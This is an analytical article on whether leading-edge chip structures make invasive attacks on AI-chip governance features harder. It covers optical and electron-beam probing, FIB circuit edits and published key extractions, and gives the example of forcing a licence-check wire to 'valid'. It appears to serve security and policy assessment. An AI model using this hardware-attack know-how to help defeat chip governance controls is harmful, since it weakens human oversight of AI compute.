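# How leading-edge chip processes change the difficulty of invasive attacks

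## How a leading-edge chip is built and what an invasive attack does

In an invasive attack on an integrated circuit, the attacker opens the chip's package and works on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The attacker may want to read a secret value, change what a circuit does, or recover the design. The instruments are mostly those that chip makers use for failure analysis, which means finding and explaining faults in their own chips: infrared microscopes, electron microscopes, and the focused ion beam (FIB), which removes or deposits material at the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Optical methods count as invasive here even when they leave the circuits intact, because they need access to the bare silicon, though some authors class them separately as semi-invasive.

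Smart cards and set-top boxes were the classic targets of invasive attacks. AI chips are now targets too, because of proposals to build in governance features that report or limit how, where or by whom the chip is used. The party that such a feature restricts may well own the chip and have physical access to it. If that party is a state with a good laboratory, the feature's usefulness depends largely on how well it resists physical attack. A common reassurance is that the newest chips are too small and too enclosed for anyone to get at, but whether that is true depends on how manufacturers build them.

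### A conventional die in cross-section

A processor begins as part of a silicon wafer a little over 0.7 mm thick. The manufacturer forms the transistors in one surface of the wafer, then builds layers of wiring, called the metal stack, over them. The side with the transistors and signal wiring is called the front, and the opposite side, which is bare silicon in a conventional chip, is called the back.

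The lowest metal layers are the finest and join neighbouring transistors. Higher layers are coarser and carry power and longer connections. *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* (Smith, 2023) says high-performance processors usually have 10 to 20 layers. Its example is Intel 4, a 2023 process with 16 layers of logic wiring. The pitch of these layers, which is the distance from one wire to the same point on the next, ranges from 30 nm to 280 nm. Two much thicker layers above them handle power and the external connectors.

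The finished die then goes into its package upside down, which is why it is called a "flip chip". The heat sink is at the top of a mounted processor, followed by a layer of thermal paste or similar material (often with a metal lid) and then the back of the die. This is hundreds of micrometres of silicon with no circuitry in it, and it makes up almost the whole thickness of the die. The transistors lie beneath it, followed by the metal stack, with its finest wires uppermost, and then the solder bumps that connect the stack to the package substrate and, through it, to the circuit board.

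This arrangement helps with cooling because the hot transistors sit close to the heat sink, separated from it only by silicon, which conducts heat well. It also helps anyone who wants to inspect the chip, and Smith notes that flip-chip assembly gave debugging tools easy access to the transistor layer.

From the front, by contrast, there are two obstacles. The metal stack is opaque and full of wires that the chip needs, and the package substrate covering it also brings in power and signals, so removing the substrate switches the chip off. At the back, removing the heat sink exposes plain silicon and leaves the chip connected to its board. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so optical probing, which uses infrared light to read the activity of transistors, works through the back. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*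 describes chip factories using the same property to find alignment marks through a wafer.

To protect secrets, designers often laid a mesh of sensor wires in the top metal layers, on the front of the chip, to detect anyone drilling through. The mesh doesn't protect against attacks from the back, which has been the easier route for about two decades.

### Four changes to this picture

Transistors have changed shape as they have shrunk. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. In older designs, the gate lay flat on top of the channel. In a FinFET, which Intel introduced in 2011, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin sheets (called nanosheets, or "ribbons" by Intel), each surrounded by the gate. Covering more of the channel reduces leakage and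 lets manufacturers pack transistors more tightly. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Samsung moved to gate-all-around at its 3 nm process in 2022, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI accelerators, did so at 2 nm. Intel introduced its version, RibbonFET, with its 18A process. Denser transistors are harder for an attacker to distinguish because the focused spot of an infrared microscope covers more of them at once.

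The metal stack has grown taller, and its lowest layers have become finer. In chips powered from the front, power and signals compete for space in some 15 layers above the transistors. Someone working from the front with a FIB has to get through those layers without cutting anything essential. The wires don't get finer with every generation, however. Smith reports that Intel's test chip with power on the back widened the tightest pitch from 30 nm to 36 nm, because the power wires no longer took up room among the signal wires.

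Backside power delivery, which Intel calls PowerVia and TSMC calls Super Power Rail, changes the chip's structure the most. In Intel's flow, as Semiconductor Engineering describes it, the factory makes the transistors together with tiny vertical power connections, builds the front metal stack, and bonds the front of the wafer to a second, blank wafer called the carrier. It then turns the assembly over, thins the original silicon from more than 700 micrometres to between 1 and 3, and builds two or more layers of power wiring on the exposed surface. The carrier stays on the chip permanently. The transistors therefore sit between signal wiring and carrier silicon on one side and power wiring on the other, so infrared imaging through the back no longer gives a clear view of them. TSMC's version goes further by using dedicated contacts to feed each transistor's source and drain (the two ends of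 its channel) directly from behind, according to a Korean press report, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026).

Hybrid bonding joins two dies or two wafers face to face, copper to copper and insulator to insulator, without solder. The joints can sit much closer together than solder bumps can, and a designer can treat two stacked dies almost as one circuit. In a June 2026 technology brief, Intel offers a variant called 18A-PT that adds hybrid bonding and vertical through-connections so that other dies can be stacked on a base die with backside power. In such a stack, a working die that the circuit cannot function without may lie between an attacker's instrument and the target.

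Makers adopted these four changes for speed, power and density. In its brief, Intel recommends PowerVia on the grounds that it reduces worst-case voltage droop (the brief dip in supply voltage when many transistors switch together) about tenfold and the area of logic blocks by 6 to 11%. Resistance to attack is a by-product. It can still be strong, but no designer chose the thickness or position of these layers with an attacker in mind, and a later process could undo the benefit for equally good commercial reasons.

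### What "2 nm" measures

The name of a process, or "node", once corresponded to a real length on the chip, but no longer does. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC A16* describes the label as a commercial convention, useful for ranking technologies but unreliable if taken literally.

Published dimensions show that process names are not measurements. "18A" suggests 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, but in Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026*, Intel's engineers describe 32 nm metal on that process, nearly 18 times the figure in the name. Its standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic, are 160 or 180 nm high. The name A16 marks the move of the power wiring. If "2 nm" and "1.6 nm" were lengths, shrinking a circuit from one to the other in both directions would raise its density by 56%, since (2/1.6)² is about 1.56. 황 gives the actual gain over N2P, TSMC's improved 2 nm process,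 as 8 to 10%, and adds that A16 leaves the gate structure and the cell size on the front almost unchanged.

Wire pitch is a better guide than the node name to whether an instrument is precise enough to attack a chip, but people tend to use the name. Attacking a "2 nm" chip with an ion beam that can cut a feature 10 nm wide sounds hopeless if they go by the name, but the chip's wire pitch is 32 nm, which makes the attack sound difficult rather than hopeless.

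### Which chips have these features now

TSMC's accounts suggest that most AI accelerators in use today are made on processes behind the leading edge. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, announced in 2024, use a custom process from TSMC's 5 nm family. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, at 66% of revenue. The 5 nm family brought in 33% of wafer revenue, the 3 nm family 30% and 2 nm only 3%. TSMC reports revenue by product type and by process separately, so these figures don't show which process any single accelerator uses, but 2 nm's share is too small to account for more than a small part of high-performance computing. Since TSMC made FinFETs until 2 nm, nearly all the accelerators it was selling in mid-2026 must have been FinFET chips with their power wiring on the front.

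| Process | Transistor | Power wiring | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm and 3 nm families | FinFET | Front | Volume production; 63% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter |
| TSMC N2 (2 nm) | Gate-all-around | Front | Volume production since the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Intel 18A | Gate-all-around | Back | Volume production, chiefly of Intel's own processors |
| TSMC A16 | Gate-all-around | Back | Volume production due around the end of the year |
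| Samsung SF2Z | Gate-all-around | Back | Volume production planned for 2027 |

N2's start date comes from Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, and Samsung's plan comes from *台積電 A16 製程將量產 法人預期這幾檔供應鏈可望受惠*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網.

Intel 18A is the only process with backside power whose chips a laboratory could already buy in a shop. Intel describes it as the first foundry process to combine gate-all-around transistors and backside power in high-volume manufacturing. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* lists Wildcat Lake, a family of PC processors, among the products made on 18A. By June 2026 an improved version, 18A-P, had reached risk production, in which a factory runs wafers before fully proving the process. Nova Lake, a later processor, will use 18A-P (Tom's Hardware, *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node*). Work on outside customers'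 programmes was unfinished as of Intel's earnings call of 29 October (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*).

A16 is the process that matters most for accelerators. In August 황 reported that TSMC had finished developing and validating it. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, a Chinese report that draws on the German site ComputerBase, says that by 30 November TSMC had told a forum in Munich that volume production would begin around the turn of the year and that the first chips would appear about a year later. It also names Nvidia as the reported first customer, with its Feynman generation of processors. Not every accelerator will use A16 even then. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that some AI accelerators may use backside power and that the choice depends on the product, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*.

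So the accelerators in data centres at the end of 2026 almost certainly still have bare silicon on their backs. If the schedule holds, accelerators with backside metal will arrive in quantity in 2028 at the earliest. Any protection that backside power gives AI chips will therefore apply only to future chips, and the older ones will keep running alongside them for years.

### Probing, circuit edit and imaging

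Invasive attacks divide by what the attacker has to end up with, and the condition in which the chip must survive follows from that.

Probing means reading signals or stored values inside the chip with a fine needle, light or a beam of electrons. It requires a working chip. A secret key travels along a wire only while the circuit that uses it is running, so the attacker has to open the package and reach the right place while keeping the power, clock and enough cooling intact. If the value appears during start-up, the chip only has to start up, and the thousands of arithmetic units that make an accelerator hot do not need to work. The chip also only has to last until the attacker has the key.

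A circuit edit cuts or joins wires inside a finished chip so that it behaves differently. The chip must keep working afterwards, and an attacker who wants its computing power will want it to run at full load for months or years. The attacker must also restore whatever the work disturbed, including the path that carries heat away from the die. Failure analysts routinely make circuit edits, usually to test a correction before paying for new masks. For that purpose, the chip only needs to run for an afternoon on a test bench, so their success does not by itself show that an edited accelerator would keep working in a server.

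Imaging records the physical structure of the chip to recover its design. Typically the analyst removes the die layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software then joins the pictures and traces how the transistors connect. This destroys the chip, which hardly matters to an attacker who has more of them. A mistake means using another chip and losing some weeks. Imaging gives the attacker a map but doesn't alter the targeted feature. Probing and editing both depend on knowing which of many billions of transistors to target, so attackers often image at least part of the die first.

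The same structure can therefore be a serious obstacle to one attack and a trivial one to another. A layer of power wiring across the back of the die obstructs an attacker who needs the chip running, because the chip cannot run without it, but an attacker who only wants images can polish it off.

### A chip that runs only under licence

Suppose an AI chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a short message that names the chip and sets a limit, such as a date or an amount of computation. The licensing authority signs it with a private key that never leaves its premises. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. A small circuit on the die checks the signature, the chip's identity and the limit at start-up and at intervals afterwards. If any check fails, the circuit slows the processor drastically or stops it.

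Probing the public key in this design gains the attacker nothing, because the key isn't secret. An edit could defeat the check if it permanently fixed the checking circuit's output wire at "valid", and imaging would show the attacker where that wire runs. If the chip also held a secret that it used to prove its identity to a remote server, probing would become worthwhile, because anyone who learned the secret could impersonate the chip.

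### The argument in four premises

The argument that small and enclosed chips are secure can now be stated in a form that evidence could refute. Its conclusion is that a state laboratory cannot defeat the governance features of leading-edge AI chips in any way that would matter, and it has four premises.

1. Defeating the feature requires work inside the die.
2. Leading-edge structures stop the instruments that such work depends on.
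3. A state cannot obtain the means that the chip maker has.
4. The effort must be repeated for every chip.

Premise 1 comes first because the other premises matter only if it holds. If the licence check in the example runs as software with a bug in it, or if disturbing the supply voltage from outside can make the circuit skip the check, the attacker does not need to open the package, and the pitch of the wires does not matter. Premise 1 depends more on how the feature is designed than on how the chip is manufactured.

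People usually have premise 2 in mind. Taken plainly, it would mean that the structures stop every instrument, but chip makers have to find faults in their own leading-edge chips, and without working instruments nobody could bring a new process into production. In Smith's account of PowerVia, ordinary debugging tools could no longer reach the transistors of a finished chip directly, and Intel treated this as a problem to work around in the design. Intel evidently succeeded, since 18A is in volume production.

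A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the maker succeeds with advantages an attacker lacks, namely the complete design files, test structures placed on the die for the purpose, and unfinished specimens taken from the production line. But the argument then depends on premise 3 instead of physics. It depends on which instruments are on the open market, which of the maker's aids an outsider could do without or reconstruct by imaging, and what a government could steal or hire.

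Premise 4 concerns how many chips an attacker must edit, and it can hold even where premises 2 and 3 have failed. A laboratory that needs three months and considerable luck to edit one accelerator has defeated the feature on only that accelerator, while a large training run uses tens of thousands. If every chip needs its own edit, a feature that any competent laboratory can break might still be effective. The premise fails if a single success transfers to the rest, for example because all the chips share one secret, or because the map from one dismantled die exposes a flaw that the attacker can exploit on the others from outside. The attacker would then face the difficulty of working inside a die only on the first few chips.

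## Smaller transistors: FinFET and gate-all-around

Feature size, resolution and signal strength are separate quantities, though people who call a transistor too small to read usually confuse them. Feature size is a dimension of the chip, such as the distance from one gate to the next. Resolution is the smallest separation at which an instrument can distinguish two sources. Signal strength is how much a reading changes when a transistor turns on, compared with the random noise in that reading. A new process makes the features somewhat smaller and may weaken the signal, but it doesn't change the microscope's resolution. An attacker can often compensate for a weak signal by measuring for longer, but poor resolution requires a different instrument or a way to separate overlapping signals.

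### How infrared light reveals a transistor's state

Silicon absorbs visible light but lets through most infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 µm. In optical probing, a microscope focuses an infrared laser through the back of the die onto the transistors. Some of the light reflects back from the transistors and the metal beyond them. The electric charge in a transistor slightly alters how strongly the silicon absorbs and bends light, so the reflection changes as the transistor switches.

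If the operator holds the beam on one spot, a detector can record how the voltage there varies over time. The signal is so small that the chip usually has to repeat the same operation many times while the instrument averages the results. If the operator scans the beam across an area and filters the signal to one frequency, the instrument maps everything that switches at that frequency.

Neither method shows a value that sits unchanged in a register, the small group of cells that holds data while a circuit works on it. Analysts read such values with laser logic state imaging, in which they stop the chip's clock and add a slight ripple to its supply voltage. Transistors that are on respond to the ripple and appear bright, while those that are off stay dark, and the pattern shows which bits are 0 and which are 1. Thermal laser stimulation reveals the same information by heating one point at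 a time and measuring small changes in the chip's supply current. Photon emission microscopy uses a sensitive camera instead of a laser to photograph the faint infrared glow that transistors emit when they switch.

All of these methods need the clear view from behind that backside power metal obstructs.

### Three gates under one spot

The wave nature of light limits how tightly a lens can focus it. Rahman and Asadi, in *Optical Analysis of Integrated Circuits*, give the usual approximation:

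R = λ / (2 × NA)

Here R is the resolution, λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, which grows with the width of the cone of light that the lens gathers and with the refractive index of the material around the focus. In air, NA stays below 1, so light with a wavelength of 1 µm resolves 500 nm at best. A solid immersion lens, a small dome of dense transparent material that rests directly on the silicon, removes the air gap, so NA can approach the refractive index of silicon, about 3.5.

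With 1,064 nm laser light and an aperture of 3.3, the formula gives a spot width of 1,064 / 6.6, or about 161 nm. Neighbouring gates at the leading edge are typically 50 nm apart, so the spot is roughly three gates wide and about as tall as a standard cell on Intel 18A. The smallest infrared spot therefore covers roughly one small logic cell at a time, rather than a single transistor.

Published resolution figures vary with the criterion used. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) uses the Rayleigh criterion, which replaces the half in the formula with 0.61, and gets about 200 nm for an aperture of about 3. Many published attacks used no immersion lens and worked with a spot of about 1 µm.

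The aperture is already close to its limit, so the remaining way to sharpen the spot is to shorten the wavelength. In *Visible Laser Probing (VLP) with GaP Solid Immersion Lens*, Eiles and Pardy (2016) reported reaching a 110 nm pitch at Intel with 577 nm yellow light. That still covers two gates at a 50 nm pitch. Visible light also requires a much thinner die, about 10 µm according to Rahman and Asadi, because silicon absorbs it strongly.

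The number of gates under the spot has changed less than you would expect from the process names. On 7 nm chips, the gates were already a little under 60 nm apart, so the spot from the same lens covered nearly three of them. An attacker who can deal with several gates under the spot at 7 nm faces the same kind of problem at 2 nm.

### What overlap does to a reading

When several transistors lie within the spot, the detector records a blend of their signals, which failure analysts call crosstalk. The blend still carries information, as a simplified example shows. Suppose three transistors stand in a row 50 nm apart, each equally bright when on, under a bell-shaped spot that is 161 nm wide at half its height. A transistor that is on contributes 1.00 to the reading if it is at the centre of the spot, 0.77 if it is 50 nm away, and 0.34 if it is 100 nm away. The operator centres the beam on each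 transistor in turn. If only the first is on, the readings are 1.00, 0.77 and 0.34. If only the middle one is on, they are 0.77, 1.00 and 0.77. Each of the eight on-off combinations gives a different set of readings, so the operator could tell them apart if the noise were low enough.

A real chip has transistors in two dimensions, with unequal brightness and positions that an outsider does not know, and the microscope drifts during the scan. As transistors are packed more tightly, the sets of readings also get closer together, so the same noise causes more mistakes. But the readings overlap gradually, so the overlap doesn't set a size below which the information disappears.

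In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) make this argument about their own microscope, whose spot was about 1 µm wide but whose scanner moved in steps of a few nanometres. They imaged the logic states of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user sets by loading memory cells, then changed its configuration slightly and imaged it again. Subtracting one image from the other revealed changes as small as a single bit in the table that defines a logic function. The method worked on 28 nm and 20 nm chips, although the 20 nm images were blurrier, possibly because the researchers could apply less ripple to that board.

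However, detecting a change is easier than reading an unknown value, and they thought the resolution was too poor to extract exact configurations by eye. In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues did read unknown values, from a 60 nm FPGA. The chip ran AES, a standard cipher, protected by masking, which splits each secret bit into several random shares so that anyone who sees only some of them learns nothing. Masking is designed for an attacker with only a few probes, but logic state imaging captures all the registers in one picture. Given the location of the key registers, the researchers compared each cell with reference images of a 0 and a 1, combined the shares and recovered all 128 bits of the key, first with three shares and then with five.

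In a second test, the researchers assumed that an attacker knew how the cipher moves data but not which register held which value. They photographed every register on two-share AES at 12 successive clock steps, which took 24 hours and needed no operator. A program that solves logical constraints then found the key in under two hours.

These attacks succeeded partly because the targeted registers were large. Each register on that FPGA occupied about 7 by 9 µm, an area of about 60 spots. A register cell 20 gates wide on Intel 18A would measure roughly 1 µm by 0.17 µm, or about six spots even with the best infrared lens. The attack on the 60 nm chip shows that an attacker doesn't need to resolve single transistors, but it doesn't show that six blurred spots are enough. Dense memory arrays are harder still because their cells are smaller than registers.

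An attacker can avoid part of the interpretation by training a model on examples. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues loaded many known keys into a chip, took laser images of each and trained neural networks to predict the key bits. The networks recovered unknown keys from other chips of the same type without knowledge of the layout. In principle this suits overlapping signals well, since the images for 0 and 1 only have to differ consistently. But the attacker must be able to choose the secret in the training chip. FPGA customers can do that, but the buyer of an accelerator may not be able to if its maker sets the key permanently at the factory.

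Failure analysts' experience with FinFETs supports the sceptics better than the formula alone does. An article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024) describes analysts probing a 16 nm FinFET chip at 1,064 nm through an immersion lens with a numerical aperture of 3.05, close to the best available. Repeated attempts on one target gave five different waveforms, because an error of one pixel could change the result. According to the article, most ways of removing crosstalk depend on simulations of the circuit or a good understanding of it. The chip's maker has both, but an outsider would first have to reconstruct the circuit by imaging.

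*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* concludes that an optical tool can hardly resolve individual gates at 7 nm and below. It adds that designers can make attacks harder by packing the sensitive cells tightly, and that the attacker still has to find those cells. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but it may not last. *Extracting signals in crosstalk environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026), presented on 5 October, introduces a technique for processes below 10 nm that uses controlled laser stimulation to isolate one transistor's signal from those of its neighbours. If the technique works widely, it will weaken the argument that overlapping signals make attacks difficult, even without a better lens.

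### Lower supply voltage

Chips on finer processes generally run at lower voltages, which weakens each transistor's signal. The loss is greatest for photon emission. Rahman and Asadi explain that a lower voltage makes the glow fainter and shifts it to longer wavelengths, where fewer detectors work well. Laser methods also lose signal, because the smaller voltage swing moves less charge.

Attackers usually compensate for a weak signal by averaging repeated readings. Random noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of readings, so if the signal halves, the attacker needs four times as many readings for the same clarity. Averaging works for a key that stays in a register or returns at every start-up, but not for a value that appears once and then changes at random, unless the attacker can stop the clock while the value is present.

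Supply voltage has fallen far less than the nanometre figures in process names. The 28 nm FPGA in *Trojan Awakener* ran at 1 V and the 20 nm one at 0.95 V. In *Modulation to the Rescue*, Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023) got clear images at 0.82 V from an Intel H610, a support chip launched with Intel's 12th-generation PC processors. They varied one supply line at a time and imaged which parts of the die responded. About 16.3% of the die responded to the main logic supply and 1.2% to the USB supply.

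They recovered no key and do not give the chip's process, so the result is weak evidence about FinFETs as such, but it is relevant to finding the target. They estimate that a laser search of the whole 8 by 12 mm die in 1 µm steps would take 111 days at a tenth of a second per position, with only one attempt at each. Separate supply lines let an attacker rule out most of that area within about a day.

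### Electron-beam probing

Electron-beam probing is not bound by the resolution limit of infrared light. A focused beam knocks low-energy electrons out of a surface, and a detector counts them. A positive voltage on the surface holds some of them back, so structures at different voltages appear in different shades. The analyst can image a fixed pattern of voltages, or hold the beam on one point and record a waveform.

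Failure analysts once used this method on wires at the front of the chip, but tall metal stacks and flip-chip packages now block access to those wires. To use it from the back, the analyst has to remove almost all the silicon behind the target, down to the shallow insulating trenches that separate the transistors, because the low-energy electrons escape only from close to the surface.

*Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared optical and e-beam probing on two specimens of the same programmable chip, made on a 180 nm process. The researchers configured both with chains of ten inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and fed in a square wave at various frequencies. They then probed one chip with light and the other with electrons, at the same position on the die.

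The optical signals were clear at 2 MHz but weakened as the frequency fell, and at 100 kHz the researchers could barely distinguish them from noise. The electron beam worked at every frequency they tried, down to 100 Hz. It also showed steady voltages and gave sharper images throughout. The researchers cite other work that reached 2 GHz, so fast signals need not be an obstacle.

Governance features can depend on signals that rarely change. In the licensed chip described earlier, the wire that carries "valid" might not change for hours. Amini and colleagues found that optical methods need fast signals, but they tested only photon emission, waveform probing and frequency mapping. They did not test logic state imaging, which an attacker who can stop the clock and vary the power supply can use to read steady values with light.

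The electron beam's disadvantage is that the chip must be thinned and run in a vacuum. A thinned die heats up locally, which changes its electrical behaviour and can crack it. One chip that the researchers had thinned to 25 µm cracked after several cycles of operation, lost a piece of silicon and failed. The usual fan and heat sink don't help in a vacuum. ASM International lists preparation, vacuum and heat among the technique's problems, along with the difficulty of connecting the chip to test equipment inside the chamber.

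The attacker only has to thin the die that far over the target. Amini and colleagues opened a small trench there, and they say an attacker would first locate the target optically. Cooling is also less of a problem when reading a key at start-up than when running an accelerator at full speed under the beam. The attacker still has to hit the right area, stop the trench at the right depth and avoid destroying the circuits there.

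### How far the 180 nm result carries over

The physical principle still applies, because a transistor's voltage affects escaping electrons in the same way whatever its shape, but the experiment becomes harder. Amini and colleagues chose their chip partly because its insulating trenches were larger, which gave them more room for error when thinning. They put the beam's resolution at about 1 nm, but electrons scatter after they enter the material, and in their set-up the affected region was typically about 35 nm across. That region is small compared with the structures of a 180 nm chip, but not compared with fins some 30 nm apart, so neighbouring transistors can begin to overlap in the image again. The researchers say that other settings would sharpen the image but require more work. In a summary table, they rate electron-beam probing as usable down to 1 nm processes and optical methods down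 to 12 nm, but they measured neither limit.

Better evidence about FinFETs comes from Intel. Amini and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Tong and others on electron-beam probing of a working FinFET circuit, with resolution down to single fins. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues, 2020), written by several of the same engineers, describes a tool that Intel built in-house. Amini and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Huening and others, which presents the technique as a way to read logic and memory arrays on advanced processes.

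So at least a chip maker can read FinFETs with an electron beam. It is much less clear what an outsider could do without the maker's aids. The 180 nm experiment cannot show this, because it used a circuit that the researchers had placed themselves.

### Touching a fin from behind

An attacker can also read a transistor by making electrical contact with it. The focused ion beam drills a narrow hole through the thinned silicon to the transistor's source or drain and fills the hole with metal, which the attacker then touches with a fine needle. In *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures* (2019), Covic, Shi and colleagues used a geometric model to calculate whether such holes would fit on FinFET chips. They did not drill any chips to test the model.

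They assumed that 100 nm of silicon remained over the target and that each hole tapered towards the transistor. A more capable ion beam drills a narrower hole at a given depth. They considered beams from 33 nm down to 10 nm wide, and asked whether an attacker could contact two neighbouring transistors at once without the metal in the two holes touching. This is harder than contacting one transistor, which, in their model, is possible almost anywhere on an unprotected back.

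| Process | Wide end of the hole, best to worst beam | Widest hole that fits side by side with another | Fins per transistor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 34 to 57 nm | 46 nm | 1 to 2 |
| 10 nm | 28 to 51 nm | 32 nm | 1 to 3 |
| 7 nm | 22 to 45 nm | 18 nm | 2 to 4 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Where the holes are too wide to sit side by side, the attacker can stagger them diagonally, but only if the transistors have enough fins to make them long enough. At 7 nm, even the best beam in the model makes holes too wide for neighbouring single-fin transistors. The attacker can reach neighbouring two-fin transistors with the best beam and four-fin transistors with the worst.

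The model probably makes attacks at 7 nm look harder than they are. Covic and colleagues derived their dimensions from a layout unit of 8, 6 and 4 nm for the three processes, which shrinks almost in proportion to the nanometre figures in their names. At 7 nm, this places neighbouring targets 28 nm apart, about half the distance between gates on real chips of that generation. On the other hand, the model covers only whether the holes fit, not whether the transistor still works after the ion beam has drilled to within nanometres of it, or whether the added metal slows the circuit enough to spoil the reading.

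The model does not cover gate-all-around transistors, whose different structure could matter. Titze, Belianinov and colleagues explain in *Probing Radiation Effects in Gate-All-Around MOSFETs using Focused Particle Beams* that this structure isolates the active parts of the transistor from the silicon beneath, much as in chips built on an insulating layer. They were studying radiation damage, but the isolation could also affect thermal laser stimulation. As Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues describe it, that method works by heating the junction between a transistor's drain and the underlying silicon, so it should give a weaker signal or none when the drain is isolated. There is less reason to expect logic state imaging to fail, because it uses reflected light, which passes through thin insulators and needs no such electrical connection.

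### Published extractions by process

Researchers have published attacks that use lasers to extract protected data from chips made on at least four processes. One is a 2017 attack by Tajik and others on the encrypted configuration of a 28 nm FPGA.

| Process | Target | What the researchers recovered | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | Microcontroller, working memory | Key | Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues |
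| 60 nm | FPGA, registers | Full AES key despite masking | Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues |
| 28 nm | FPGA, decryption circuit | Protected configuration data | Tajik and others |
| 20 nm | FPGA, dedicated key memory | Key | Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues |

All four processes used flat transistors. No one appears to have published a way of extracting a key optically from a FinFET chip, or by any invasive method from a gate-all-around chip.

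Optical reading of FinFETs has gone further than that record suggests. According to *Trojan Awakener*, Intel used logic state imaging on single inverters in a 14 nm test chip, a size at which it was already making FinFETs. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues cite failure analysts who had used optical probing at 10 nm. In both cases, engineers were examining circuits for faults and knew where to look.

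Chip makers are doing the same with gate-all-around transistors. Intel engineers presented *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) at a failure-analysis conference in November 2025. At the same event, researchers from TSMC and the instrument maker Thermo Fisher presented a poster, *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), on electron-beam probing of an A16 device. Neither presentation was about extracting secrets from a chip.

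The gap between 20 nm and the leading edge is weak evidence that newer chips are safe. University groups choose chips they can afford to break and can load with known keys, which favours older programmable chips. Amini and colleagues give cost and availability as reasons for using a 180 nm part. A state laboratory that had read a key from a 5 nm accelerator would probably not publish the result. But the published successes don't show that a state laboratory could read such a key, because they relied on registers many times larger than the spot or on training chips with keys the researchers had chosen.

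## Dense metal stacks: reaching and altering wires from the front

A signal that travels only a few micrometres, say from a register to the logic beside it, usually stays in the lowest metal layers. In a leading-edge processor, a dozen or more layers lie above it. To read the signal from the front, an attacker has to detach the die from its package, find another way to power it, then drill through those layers with the ion beam and fill the hole with metal to make a contact.

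*Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a 2011 paper by Livengood, Tan and colleagues at Intel, says that ten or more metal layers make it "virtually impossible" to reach transistor signals from the front. That claim was about 32 nm and 22 nm chips, and metal stacks have since become taller and finer. But longer connections run in higher layers, where they are easier to reach, so the difficulty depends on where the target wire runs and how narrow a hole the attacker can make.

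### Aspect ratio

The aspect ratio of a hole is its depth divided by its width:

R = D / w

If the target lies 3 µm below the surface, a beam that achieves a depth-to-width ratio of 10 needs an opening 300 nm wide. If the wires near the surface repeat every 80 nm, that opening crosses nearly four of them. At a ratio of 5, the opening is 600 nm wide and crosses between seven and eight. A hole that passed between two neighbouring wires without touching either would have to fit a gap of about 40 nm, which would take a ratio of 75.

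Published ratios are far below that. Two papers from a research group centred on the University of Florida, both citing the same 2014 study, put the best ion beams at 8.3 and about 10. *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), a brochure from EAG Laboratories, which sells chip editing as a service, gives 20. Even at 20, the opening in the example would be 150 nm wide and span almost two wires.

The example slightly overstates the attacker's difficulty, because holes taper and wires get coarser towards the top. At a ratio of 10, the hole is only 30 nm wide 300 nm above the target, where the wires are densest. It reaches its full 300 nm width at the top, where the wires may be as much as 280 nm apart, as in Intel 4's coarsest logic layer. However, the attacker also has to fill the hole with metal. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) note in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing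 Solutions* that the achievable ratio is much lower for depositing metal than for drilling, because the gas that supplies the metal does not easily reach the bottom of a narrow hole.

The choice of ion involves a similar compromise. Most instruments use gallium, whose heavy ions remove material quickly but, according to Wang and colleagues, have a usable precision of only somewhat under 100 nm. Helium can shape structures at about 5 nm but removes material much more slowly. Neon lies between the two in mass, and *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports trenches as narrow as 14 nm cut with neon beams. The same review warns that helium and neon form gas bubbles and create defects far below the cut surface, which is a serious drawback if working transistors lie there.

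### Exposed area

Before manufacturing a chip, designers want to know how much of a sensitive wire an attacker could reach. In *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (2016), Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues proposed a measure called exposed area, the part of the wire over which an attacker can centre a hole without completely severing any wire above. Only complete cuts count, because a partly cut wire usually still carries its signal.

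In the simplest version, which Wang and colleagues set out, the hole severs a covering wire if its centre lies within a distance d of the wire's far edge:

d = (D − T) / (2R)

Here D is the depth from the covering wire to the target, T is the thickness of the covering wire and R is the aspect ratio. The formula gives the radius of the tapering hole at the underside of the covering wire.

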